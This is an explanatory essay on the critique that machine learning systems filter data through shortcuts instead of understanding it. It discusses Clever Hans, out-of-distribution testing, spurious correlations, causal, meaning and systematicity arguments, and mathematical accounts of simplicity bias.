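# The shortcut-learning critique of AI: whether machine learning systems understand or only filter data

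## What a shortcut is, and what it means to call AI a data filter

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning system reaches the right answers through a cue its makers did not intend, and goes wrong when that cue is missing. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass behind them. Some critics of AI conclude from such cases that machine learning systems are elaborate data filters, which use statistical regularities to turn inputs into outputs without understanding them. The usual comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from the people watching him.

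### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin. By 1904 Hans was drawing crowds by tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof, and he also seemed to spell, keep track of the calendar and name musical notes. He answered strangers' questions even when von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. That September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a closer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments in October and November.

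Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911; German original 1907) describes a simple, decisive test in which Pfungst gave Hans some problems whose answers the questioner knew and others whose answers nobody present knew. Shown number cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the totals, he got 29 right.

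The horse evidently needed something from the people. Pfungst fitted large blinders and found that Hans was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of 35 trials when he certainly could not. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and saw the cue. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, they raised their heads with a tiny jerk, and Hans stopped. They were unaware of both movements. As a last check, Pfungst gave the signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Stooping to write a note was enough to start the horse tapping, even when no one had asked a question.

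Hans's score was excellent under ordinary conditions, and a thousand more ordinary performances would not have lowered it, because the cue and the right answer always arrived together. Pfungst had to build a situation in which the cue did not accompany the right answer. His experiments settled what Hans was doing, but they did not test whether some other training could teach a horse to count.

### Training, and two ways of testing

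A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable values, its parameters. Training starts from a collection of examples, each of them an input *x* paired with the right answer *y*: a photograph, say, and the word "cow". The model computes an output, a loss function measures how far that output is from the right answer, and an algorithm shifts the parameters a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller. Many repetitions bring down the average loss over the *n* examples,

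(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *f*θ is the model with parameters θ and ℓ is the loss. Inputs and answers go into this formula, and reasons do not. No term in it separates an answer that rests on the cow from one that rests on the grass. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, trace much of the trouble to this: if the grass is easier to learn and goes with the label often enough, training will favour the grass.

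To find out whether training has worked, developers test the model on examples they held back. Usually they shuffle the whole collection and split it at random, so that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. This is called an in-distribution test. It can detect a model that has only memorised its training examples, because memory does not help with new ones, but not a model that relies on a regularity running through the entire collection, because the held-back examples have that regularity too. Detecting the second problem requires an out-of-distribution test, whose examples differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs of cows on beaches. Pfungst tested Hans in a similar way by using a questioner who did not know the answer.

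Whether a test is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data, and it has become harder to know what that data contains. ImageNet-C, a long-standing test for image models, adds blur, noise and similar damage to clean photographs. Models now train on huge collections of images scraped from the web, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found many blurred and noisy pictures in one of them. A good score on the old test may therefore only show that a model has trained on similar images. They devised six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of small photographs or from bent vertical lines, and tested dozens of models and 19 people in a laboratory on them. The best models matched or beat the best of the people. A filter therefore does not always fail when the data change, and critics need to specify which changes they mean.

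"Out-of-distribution" is even harder to define for language models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that developers train these models in several stages, each with its own data, and often do not disclose what the data were. A programming request in an odd format may resemble material from pretraining, the long initial stage of training on a mass of text, but be unlike anything in the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions. Whether such a request is out-of-distribution therefore depends on which stage is meant.

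### The claim in its weak and strong forms

Critics who call AI a data filter mean that it keeps whatever in the input statistically predicts the output and discards the rest. This description is not tied to any particular theory, and on its own it is hardly a criticism, since a rule that recognises cows by their shape does the same. The criticism depends on a further claim about which regularities the system keeps, and experiments can test that claim. If a classifier relies on the grass around a cow, replacing the grass and leaving the cow should change its answers.

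The weak form of the critique is that machine learning systems often rely on the wrong cues. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that the systems learn statistical associations that yield correct answers, sometimes for the wrong reasons, and so fail unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. The strong form is that such systems cannot understand at all, however well they score. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) attributes a version of it to the linguist Emily Bender and co-authors, who hold that large language models mimic without understanding and have no intention to communicate. Mitchell also judged that the systems of 2021 did not understand their data in the human sense, but she left open whether more data and larger networks could change this or whether something more basic was missing.

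No amount of evidence for the weak form establishes the strong one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary student, Bob, who learns a history chapter by rote and does very well in an exam full of questions about the number of Hannibal's elephants, while Alice, who loves the subject, struggles. Bob has taken a shortcut, but nobody would infer that he is incapable of understanding history. Getting from "this system took a shortcut" to "no system of this kind can do otherwise" requires a separate argument about what training on regularities could ever produce.

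The strong form of the claim also needs a definition of "understand". If it means being able to cope when the regularities change, then a system that copes with a wide enough range of changes is evidence against the claim. The view that no behaviour could count as understanding is a philosophical position, perhaps a good one, but test results can't support or refute it.

### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

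Geirhos and colleagues built a small example that isolates a shortcut. They trained a small three-layer neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. On test pictures where location no longer gave away the answer, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where stars appear rather than what they look like.

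At least three rules would have worked on the training pictures: judging by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the right choice, and people choose it because they already expect shape to matter. The network's design also affected which rule it learned. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, could not have used location in this way.

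Geirhos and colleagues generalise from the example to four sets of decision rules. A decision rule is any way of assigning outputs to inputs. Each set in the table lies inside the one above it.

| Set | What a rule must do to belong | With stars and moons |
|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | Nothing; useless rules belong too | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| Rules that fit the training data | Give the right answers on the training examples | Memorise every training picture |
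| Rules that pass an in-distribution test | Also give the right answers on new examples from the same source | Go by location, or count white pixels |
| The intended rule | Also work on examples that differ systematically | Go by shape |

A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails where the intended rule would still work. An out-of-distribution test exposes only the shortcuts it disturbs, so passing the test doesn't rule out others. For example, varying the size of the stars and moons breaks the pixel-counting rule but not the location rule. A network that used location would pass, and its makers might conclude that it had learned shapes.

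*Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the paper that three of its authors wrote for The Gradient, therefore distinguishes performing well on a dataset from having an ability. It proposes that nobody should credit a machine with a high-level ability, such as language understanding, when shortcut learning adequately explains the result. The rule echoes Morgan's Canon, an old maxim of animal psychology. It is a sensible default for interpreting scores, but it also requires the sceptic to name a shortcut that would produce the result.

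Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bristol, also uses "shortcut" for the choices researchers made to avoid hard or costly problems, such as settling for correlations when an explanation was out of reach. AIhub's *Shortcuts to artificial intelligence* (2020) gives a brief account. Builders take these design shortcuts knowingly, whereas a model's shortcut usually surprises them. The two are connected, because if the field had insisted on causes from the start, its models would have been less likely to use grass as a sign of a cow.

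### What makes a correlation spurious

Researchers usually say that a model with a shortcut relies on a "spurious" correlation. In statistics, a correlation is generally called spurious when two things vary together but neither causes the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tides varies with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon affects both. A model that predicted tides from moonlight would be relying on a spurious correlation by this definition, but it might keep predicting reasonably well, which is not really what people mean when they complain about shortcuts.

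Researchers have not agreed on a better definition. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is not predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object, in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), that a spurious attribute can match the label perfectly in the data, so how well it predicts the label cannot determine whether it is spurious. They call a correlation spurious when it runs through a feature that is not relevant to the task, and relevance depends on the task. Their example is a set of photographs to sort into landbirds and waterbirds, where the same pictures and labels could serve two different tasks. The water in the background is a spurious cue if the aim is to classify the birds by their own features, but it is the relevant feature if the aim is to classify them by habitat, in which case the shape of the bird becomes spurious.

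The same difficulty is sharper in language. Gardner and colleagues argue in *Competency Problems* (2021) that in a complex language task *every* simple correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. On this view, the word "excellent" in a film review should not favor either label by itself, because the rest of the sentence may reverse its meaning. Formally, the probability p(*y* | *x*ᵢ) of a label *y* given one feature *x*ᵢ alone should be the same for every label. Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that single features will correlate with labels in all but very rare circumstances, so the criterion would make nearly all of them spurious. Someone who knows the domain has to decide which of these correlations threaten a system. Eisenstein seems right in practice, though accepting this view means giving up on a test for spuriousness that uses only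 the data. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a set of test images, makes a similar allowance for pictures. It accepts that people use context too, and treats reliance on a background as harmful when the background alone is enough to produce the label with no such object in the image.

Bell and Wang looked at what researchers do in the absence of an agreed definition. In 287 papers on the subject they found only 12 that relied on causation. The others judged correlations by what they did in use, and often by more than one standard:

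- *Generalisability* (126 papers): the correlation should hold on data the model has not seen.
- *Relevance* (104 papers): it should have to do with the task.
- *Harm* (80 papers): it should not injure or demean anyone.
- *Likeness to human reasoning* (53 papers): it should be one that a person would use.

None of these standards is as firm as it sounds. No correlation holds under every imaginable change of data, so requiring a model to generalise means nothing until someone specifies which data it must generalise to. It is odd to require a medical system to rely on the same patterns as people when its purpose is to detect what doctors miss. A faint pattern that indicated disease in scans from every hospital, but that no radiologist uses, would fail that requirement even though it generalised.

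The standards can also conflict when applied to a system already in use. Online abuse falls disproportionately on minority groups, so comments that mention those groups are more likely to be abusive. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable. It will probably persist, so a filter for toxic comments that relies on it is not using a spurious correlation by the standard of generalisability. But the same filter penalises people who mention their own identity in passing, and such systems have often rated neutral words like "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. The correlation is therefore spurious by the standard of harm, and collecting more comments from the same forums would only make it look better established.

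## Arguments that finding patterns is not understanding

A model that takes a shortcut has found the wrong pattern, but the strong form of the critique is that a system could find the right patterns and still understand nothing. Critics have supported this claim with arguments about causation, meaning, what test scores measure, and the ability to recombine ideas. Some of these arguments prove much more than others.

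### Causation

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the causal argument its exact form. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, divides questions into three levels. Association is about what one thing tells you about another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. Intervention is about what happens when somebody acts, for example by doubling a price. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Information from a lower level cannot answer a question at a higher one. From there the argument is short:

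1. Records that someone gathers by watching, without interfering, show only how things go together.
2. Different causal arrangements can produce identical records and still differ in what would happen if someone stepped in and changed something.
3. Machine learning systems learn from such records.
4. So they cannot learn what would happen under a change, however many records they have.

Two yes/no variables are enough to show how identical records can hide a causal difference. Let X be whether the ground is muddy and Y whether it rained, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose that each is true on half of all days and that they agree on 90% of days:

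| | No rain (Y = 0) | Rain (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No mud (X = 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Mud (X = 1) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If mud causes rain, a coin toss could decide whether there is mud, and rain would match mud nine times in ten. If rain causes mud, the coin toss would decide whether it rains, and mud would match rain nine times in ten. Both cases give the same table of probabilities, and in both, someone who sees mud should expect rain with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.

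Now suppose someone hoses the ground until it is muddy. Pearl writes this as do(X = 1), meaning that an outside action sets X and overrides whatever normally determines it. If mud causes rain, Y still depends on X as before, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9. If rain causes mud, the hose has no effect on the weather and the probability stays at 0.5. We know that rain causes mud, but the table doesn't show it. Data from a million more days would only make the same four numbers more precise. Changing the loss function would not help either, because any given model has the same average loss whichever way the causation runs.

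The number of causal structures that fit the same observations grows quickly with the number of variables. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, considers systems in which one variable is a fair coin and each of the others copies a single "parent". With ten variables, there are a billion possible wirings, and under all of them an observer sees the ten variables agree every time. Forcing one variable to 0 also sets to 0 the variables that copy it, directly or through others, and does not affect the rest. Doing this to each variable in turn, with enough repetitions, therefore reveals the whole structure, which observation alone cannot do. Emadi also proves that someone who already knows which variables directly affect which can work out the effects of interventions from observations, provided that the random influences are independent and every combination of values sometimes occurs.

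This mathematics applies to people as well as machines. A person who had only the table would face the same limit. People overcome it by acting on the world and by listening to others who have, so the argument depends on whether machine learning systems can do the same.

Training on text gives these systems one way around this limit, because people write down what happened when they changed things. Medical journals, for example, report a great many experiments. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview conducted after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Pearl accepted that the restrictions between levels no longer held when the data was text. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by a firing squad of two riflemen would still be dead if one of them had held fire. With some prompting, it answered correctly that the other rifleman's shot would have been enough.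 Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, and predicted that it would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

The other way to learn the effects of interventions is to act. Pearl acknowledged this in the 2018 paper, which says that children learn these effects by playing and planning programs learn them by acting. But not every action is a true intervention. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, prove that an action qualifies when the agent's own decision sets the variable, independently of whatever usually causes it. A program that changes a setting and reruns some code normally meets this condition. An agent that turned on the heating only on cold days would not, and it might conclude that heating makes the weather cold.

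A system can even learn how to experiment from records alone. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate an expert working on small systems of five variables, A to E. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximize a chosen variable. In all the training examples, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent on systems where D was the main influence on E. The agent ran its own experiments, found the link and achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, including rules based on correlations. It did have to intervene during the test, because observation alone was not enough to find the link.

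The causal argument still supports a narrower claim, that a model may have read about many experiments and still answer a causal question by correlation. Training will not correct this if the answer happens to be right. Chang and Geng gave six language models 1,360 causal scenarios and counted how often each fell back on correlational reasoning. The rate was 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.7% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 corrected about a quarter of its errors when told only that an answer was wrong, and 78% when the flaw in its causal reasoning was pointed out. So the model could often do the causal reasoning but had not done it unprompted, which looks much more like a shortcut than an inability to reason causally.

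### Meaning

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle described a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. The person receives questions in Chinese, follows the rules for manipulating the symbols, and sends out fluent answers without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough to understand what they mean. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*, Stevan Harnad later recast the difficulty as the "symbol-grounding problem". At some point, a symbol has to connect to something other than another symbol. Otherwise, learning what the symbols mean is like trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

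Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this into an argument about what a language model can learn. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file. "Meaning" is a relation between a form and something outside language, above all the intent that a speaker uses it to convey. To understand an expression is to get from the form to the intent. Their reasoning runs as follows:

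1. Meaning relates forms to things outside language.
2. A language model trains only on forms.
3. Forms by themselves do not carry enough information to recover that relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning, whatever its design and however much text it has.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict what one of them will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. Small talk goes well. When the remaining islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can pass as the other person by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages drew that reply before. Then a bear attacks, and the islander begs for help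 making a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear and has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which continued it with "You're not going to get away with this!"

In a more restricted example, a model trains on all the Java programs on the code-hosting site GitHub without seeing what any program does when it runs. It should fail if asked to run one, because the text of the code doesn't show what running it would involve. Colleagues objected that the collection would include unit tests, which are small programs that state what output other code should give. Bender and Koller accepted this as partial grounding, but thought a developer would have to equip the model to recognise them as tests. They also exempted systems that train on text combined with photographs or other data about the world.

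Bender and Koller build on Searle, but a machine's performance could count against their argument in a way it could not count against his. Searle starts by supposing that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so good answers from a machine would not challenge his conclusion. Bender and Koller predict that a system with access only to form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test, so success on such tests would be evidence against them. Advice about bears is a poor test for a system trained on the web, which has plenty of it, whereas the octopus had only one private conversation to learn from.

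The best-known reply is that meaning doesn't require a link to things in the world. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out that many meaningful words, such as "justice", refer to nothing you could point at, and that people can easily think about an aphid-sized accordion. Even concrete words seem to get their meaning from something other than what they refer to. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online, and people would still recognise it as a stamp because of its connection with paying, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory: a concept's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts. Similarly, most people find *f* = *ma* meaningful, although they could say very little about what force and mass ultimately are.

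If that is right, finding out whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to one another. Knowing that it trains on text to predict words is not enough. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text could supply the right relations because human thought produced the text, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. An experiment that van Duijn and colleagues describe fits this idea. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model with no access to images, a few examples of direction words such as "left" or "north" in a small grid world laid out as text. GPT-3 then used other direction words correctly, even after the researchers rotated the whole world, which preserved the relations between directions. When they scrambled the directions instead, it failed. GPT-3 had evidently already learned how the directions relate to one another, and needed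 only a few examples to map them onto the grid.

Not everyone accepts that such relations amount to meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even the word "and" has no meaning when a language model produces it. "And" is the most favourable case for Piantadosi and Hill, because it refers to no object and many philosophers identify its meaning with the rules for reasoning with it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises the more specific worry that conceptual role theories have traditionally required sensitivity to how thoughts combine and what follows from them, as well as to which words resemble which. It also gives another reply to the octopus argument. According to the prevailing view among philosophers of language, people often refer to things they have never encountered, because they use words with a history that leads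 back to someone who did. A model that learned its words from those people might inherit the connection.

Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus could not pick out a coconut, and that this is a real gap in its knowledge of coconuts. They disagree with Bender and Koller about whether such a partial grasp counts as meaning, and the field has not settled the question. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

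Fewer systems now fit the description of the octopus, because many models take in images and sound, and some act as agents. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it has had some contact with what "delete" refers to. Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument, but they note that most of the feedback reaches the model as more text, and that it changes the model's parameters only if developers later train on it. They also know of no test of whether acting changes how a model represents the words involved.

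### Measurement

When a test has a name like "reading comprehension", it is easy to assume that a high score shows comprehension. The measurement argument is that it does not:

1. Quite different strategies can earn the same score on a test.
2. Some of them do not use the ability that gives the test its name.
3. So the score alone does not establish that a system has the ability.

In the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues, location and shape gave equally good results, so good results could not show which one a system had learned. AI researcher François Chollet argued more broadly in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that, with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so such skill is weak evidence of intelligence. He would rather measure how efficiently a system learns new skills.

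In 1903 Lloyd Morgan advised animal psychologists not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would account for it. Geirhos and colleagues adapted this principle, known as Morgan's Canon, into their rule about shortcuts. They want the rule to guard against the tacit assumption that anything that performs like a person must work like one. People find it hard to imagine solving a difficult problem in any way but their own, so they do not think to check for other ways.

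This argument is hard to fault as a point about evidence, but it assigns a burden of proof, and a system that fails to meet that burden may still have the ability. Geirhos and colleagues state that their advice does not imply that neural networks cannot acquire high-level abilities. A failed test does not prove that an ability is absent, either. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a person shows on a given occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because the question was confusingly worded. A language model may similarly fail because it cannot produce an answer in the required format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. Comparisons with people can also be lopsided, as when the human participants get instructions and practice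 trials and the model gets neither.

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the habit of dismissing an animal's capacity because it does not take a recognisably human form. Morgan warned about the opposite mistake, crediting animals with too much, and a rule that guards only against that mistake will tend to lead people into anthropodenial.

How much the canon excludes also depends on what counts as an adequate explanation. Pfungst could explain Clever Hans's performance by a cue because he found the cue, removed it and saw the performance collapse. If Hans had still added correctly when no one person in the room knew all the numbers, that explanation would have failed and the horse would have deserved some credit. The same holds for a machine that repeatedly passes tests designed to defeat shortcuts, or proves something nobody had proved before.

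### Systematicity and abstraction

Someone who can understand "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog". Philosophers call this systematicity: the ability to take ideas apart and put them together in new ways. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made its absence one of the main charges against neural networks in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). Marcus's example is an invented word. Told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, people can say at once whether they have one and whether their friends do. They have grasped a rule, and they can apply it to any family at all. The argument goes roughly like this:

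1. Understanding involves abstract rules and concepts that apply to any suitable case, including unfamiliar ones.
2. Deep learning, meaning the training of many-layered neural networks, fits associations to large numbers of examples and has no built-in means of representing such rules.
3. So these networks will do well near their examples and poorly on new combinations.

Behaviour can be evidence that something has concepts even if it cannot discuss them. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) borrows a case from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. A dog treats one neighbouring dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and another always as a threat. The simplest explanation is that it has separate representations of the two dogs and of the two roles, and can combine them. In a real example, Irene Pepperberg asked the parrot Alex how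 two objects were the same or different, and he could answer about shape or colour even for objects he had never seen before.

Language models have a mixed record on this standard. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the reversal curse, in which a model that learned in training that A is B often cannot supply A when given B. For example, it may name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Marcus would predict this kind of asymmetry. However, models easily reverse such facts when the prompt states them. The fault therefore seems to lie in how training stores facts, since a system that could not grasp the relation at all would fail in both settings. Models have also correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it, making mistakes that no person who could define it would make.

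The philosopher Cameron Buckner answered the charge about abstraction in "Empiricism without Magic" (2018). Empiricists such as John Locke held that all ideas come from experience, but they never quite explained how seeing triangles with particular angles gives someone the idea of a triangle in general. Buckner argues that image-recognising networks show a mechanism. One layer detects simple features, and the next keeps the strongest responses in each neighbourhood and discards their exact positions. After many rounds of this, pictures of a chair from different angles end up with similar representations, even though they have very little in common pixel by pixel. The network forms a general representation by discarding irrelevant variation, without any built-in rule about chairs. Discarding information may therefore be how abstraction works, although the phrase "data filter" makes it sound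 like a defect.

Buckner's account is convincing for categories that one can see, but less obviously covers rules like the one for schmisters. Piantadosi and Hill sketch how networks might acquire such rules. A symbol means "and" if combining it with two trues gives true and combining it with any other pair of truth values gives false. Any internal states that interact in this pattern can serve as that symbol, and a network could adjust its parameters until some of its states do. They cite work by Piantadosi showing that a learner could build logic, numbers and recursion in this way without starting with any of them. A network could therefore become systematic, but ordinary training may not make it so, and the reversal curse suggests that training sometimes makes networks only partly systematic.

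Boge takes a position between Marcus and Buckner, arguing that networks have "functional concept proxies", internal structures that function as concepts much of the time but fail in some circumstances in ways that reveal they are proxies. Boge also rejects the idea that a network must be unremarkable because it is only a function fitted to data. A human body is, chemically, only a very complicated arrangement of molecules, but it can do things that simpler arrangements cannot.

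### Shortcuts in people and animals

Most people take shortcuts too, so taking them does not show that a learner cannot understand. The imaginary student Bob, who learned a history chapter by rote, was doing what education researchers call "surface learning", and Geirhos and colleagues report that it improves results on typical multiple-choice exams. Essay questions discourage it. The type of exam therefore partly determines how students learn, and developers who reward a model for its score on a narrow test should expect a similar effect.

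Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart similar colours, which was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for the odour. The paper's source for this story is a personal communication from the early 1990s, so it is an anecdote rather than a published result, but better-documented findings resemble it. For instance, an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal also predicts food. Some image classifiers similarly base their decisions on one predictive pixel and ignore everything else.

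These comparisons do not show that machines and people are equally prone to shortcuts. People recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, but Geirhos and colleagues note that removing the surroundings affects them much less than it affects neural networks. Some students plainly do understand history, so a defender of machine learning who compares machines with students has to produce the equivalent, a system that still succeeds when the shortcuts are removed.

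### When the odd cue is real

The critique usually assumes that people can tell a trick from a genuine regularity, but Boge describes a case in which they cannot. A network trained on a huge body of data that scientists understand poorly comes to rely on a feature that nobody recognises or has a concept for, and its predictions stay correct on new data. Boge calls this the "actually smart Hans" problem, after Clever Hans, who seemed to know arithmetic but was reading people's posture. In Boge's case, the network has found a genuine regularity, although it seems to be using a meaningless cue.

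Boge's example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition it far outperformed about a hundred rival methods, and in two thirds of cases its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements. Piantadosi and Hill add that AlphaFold's training data contained no zinc ions, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. It appears to have learned some chemistry that the data did not state. A staff member at Foldit, an online protein-folding game, remarked that AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly improving anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

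A shortcut and a discovery can look the same at first, because both are features that predict the answer and that no expert would have chosen. Only further tests under changed conditions can tell them apart, so a critic who rejects a cue just because it is strange may be rejecting a discovery.

Boge's problem also separates what a system has grasped from what people grasp by using it, though the word "understanding" is often used for both. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, is fairly pessimistic about what people can grasp this way. A network can give scientists an explanation only if it contains one, and they usually do not know whether it does. They can still use it to find information that goes into an explanation, provided they investigate thoroughly. A system might therefore be right for good reasons without improving its users' understanding.

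### How far each argument reaches

The causal argument covers any person or machine that has learned only by watching. It applies in full to a classifier trained on photographs of cows, because the photographs only record observations. It does not apply to an agent that runs its own experiments, and it applies only in part to a language model, which can read about other people's experiments. The measurement argument is broader because it holds for every test of every learner. But it limits only what an examiner may conclude about a learner, and so leaves open what the learner can become.

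Searle's argument also applies to programs that don't learn. A programmer who never looked at any data could have written the rule book in the Chinese Room, so if he is right, the problem is with running a program rather than with finding patterns. Bender and Koller's narrower argument concerns systems that learn from text alone, and they say it does not extend to those that also learn from pictures or from the results of running code.

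Marcus's argument depends more than the others on which system is tested. How well a network recombines what it has learned varies with its design, its training, and whether a fact is in its parameters or its prompt, so a failure in one model is not evidence about every system that learns from data.

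## Mathematical results on why training favours shortcuts

A classifier that recognises cows by the grass has learned a real pattern in its training photographs. Information theory can be used to calculate how much ignoring the cow adds to its training loss.

### What it costs to ignore a feature

Let Y be the label, S the intended feature (the shape of the animal) and Z the shortcut feature (the background). The entropy H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains for someone who knows Z. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The lowest average loss that any model can reach from Z alone is H(Y | Z), and from both features it is H(Y | Z, S). Ignoring S therefore costs

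I(Y; S | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | Z, S)

bits per example. Suppose that every cow in the training set stands on grass and no other animal does. The background then settles the label, both terms are zero, and ignoring the animal's shape costs nothing. A filter that kept only the background would do as well as any model could.

If shape also determines the label, ignoring the background does not raise the lowest achievable loss either, so a model can reach the same loss using either feature alone. When the background is an imperfect shortcut, a model can reach a lower loss by using shape. If half the photographs show cows and the background matches the label in 90% of all photographs, ignoring shape raises the lowest achievable loss by 0.47 bits per photograph, while ignoring the background still does not raise it.

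A learner that found the lowest possible loss would use the shape in that case. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that networks often rely on the shortcut even when the intended feature determines the label. So the information argument explains why a shortcut can survive training, but not why training so often produces one. The rest of the explanation must come from how training searches for a rule.

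### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to settle on simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight cuts are needed to separate the classes using that feature alone. One cut is enough if all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, while four are needed if the two classes alternate in five bands along a line.

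One experiment used data with 50 features, each of which was enough to determine the label. A single cut separated the classes on one feature, while the other 49 were arranged in five bands. Shuffling a feature's values among the test examples breaks its link with the label, which shows whether a trained network relies on that feature. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 banded features at once changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. When the simple feature was removed from the data, networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the banded features.

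The same thing happened with pictures. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks scored 100% by using only the digits, and swapping the photographs around did not change their answers. Yet one of those networks could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

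Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. The training data had one single-cut feature, one three-band feature, and noise in all the other inputs. After training, the weights on the single-cut feature are larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly √*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. The weights on the three-band feature barely change from their random starting values.

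A further experiment suggests that networks favour simple features even when more complex ones are more accurate. The researchers made the simple feature noisy, so that it gave the right answer only 95% of the time, and left the banded features perfect. The networks still relied on the noisy feature alone and scored about 95% on new examples from the same distribution, so the shortcut did harm even without a shift in the data. An extensive search over training settings didn't help. However, these data sets are artificial, with a clean division between simple and complex features, and it is only a hypothesis that the shortcut features in real data are simple in this sense.

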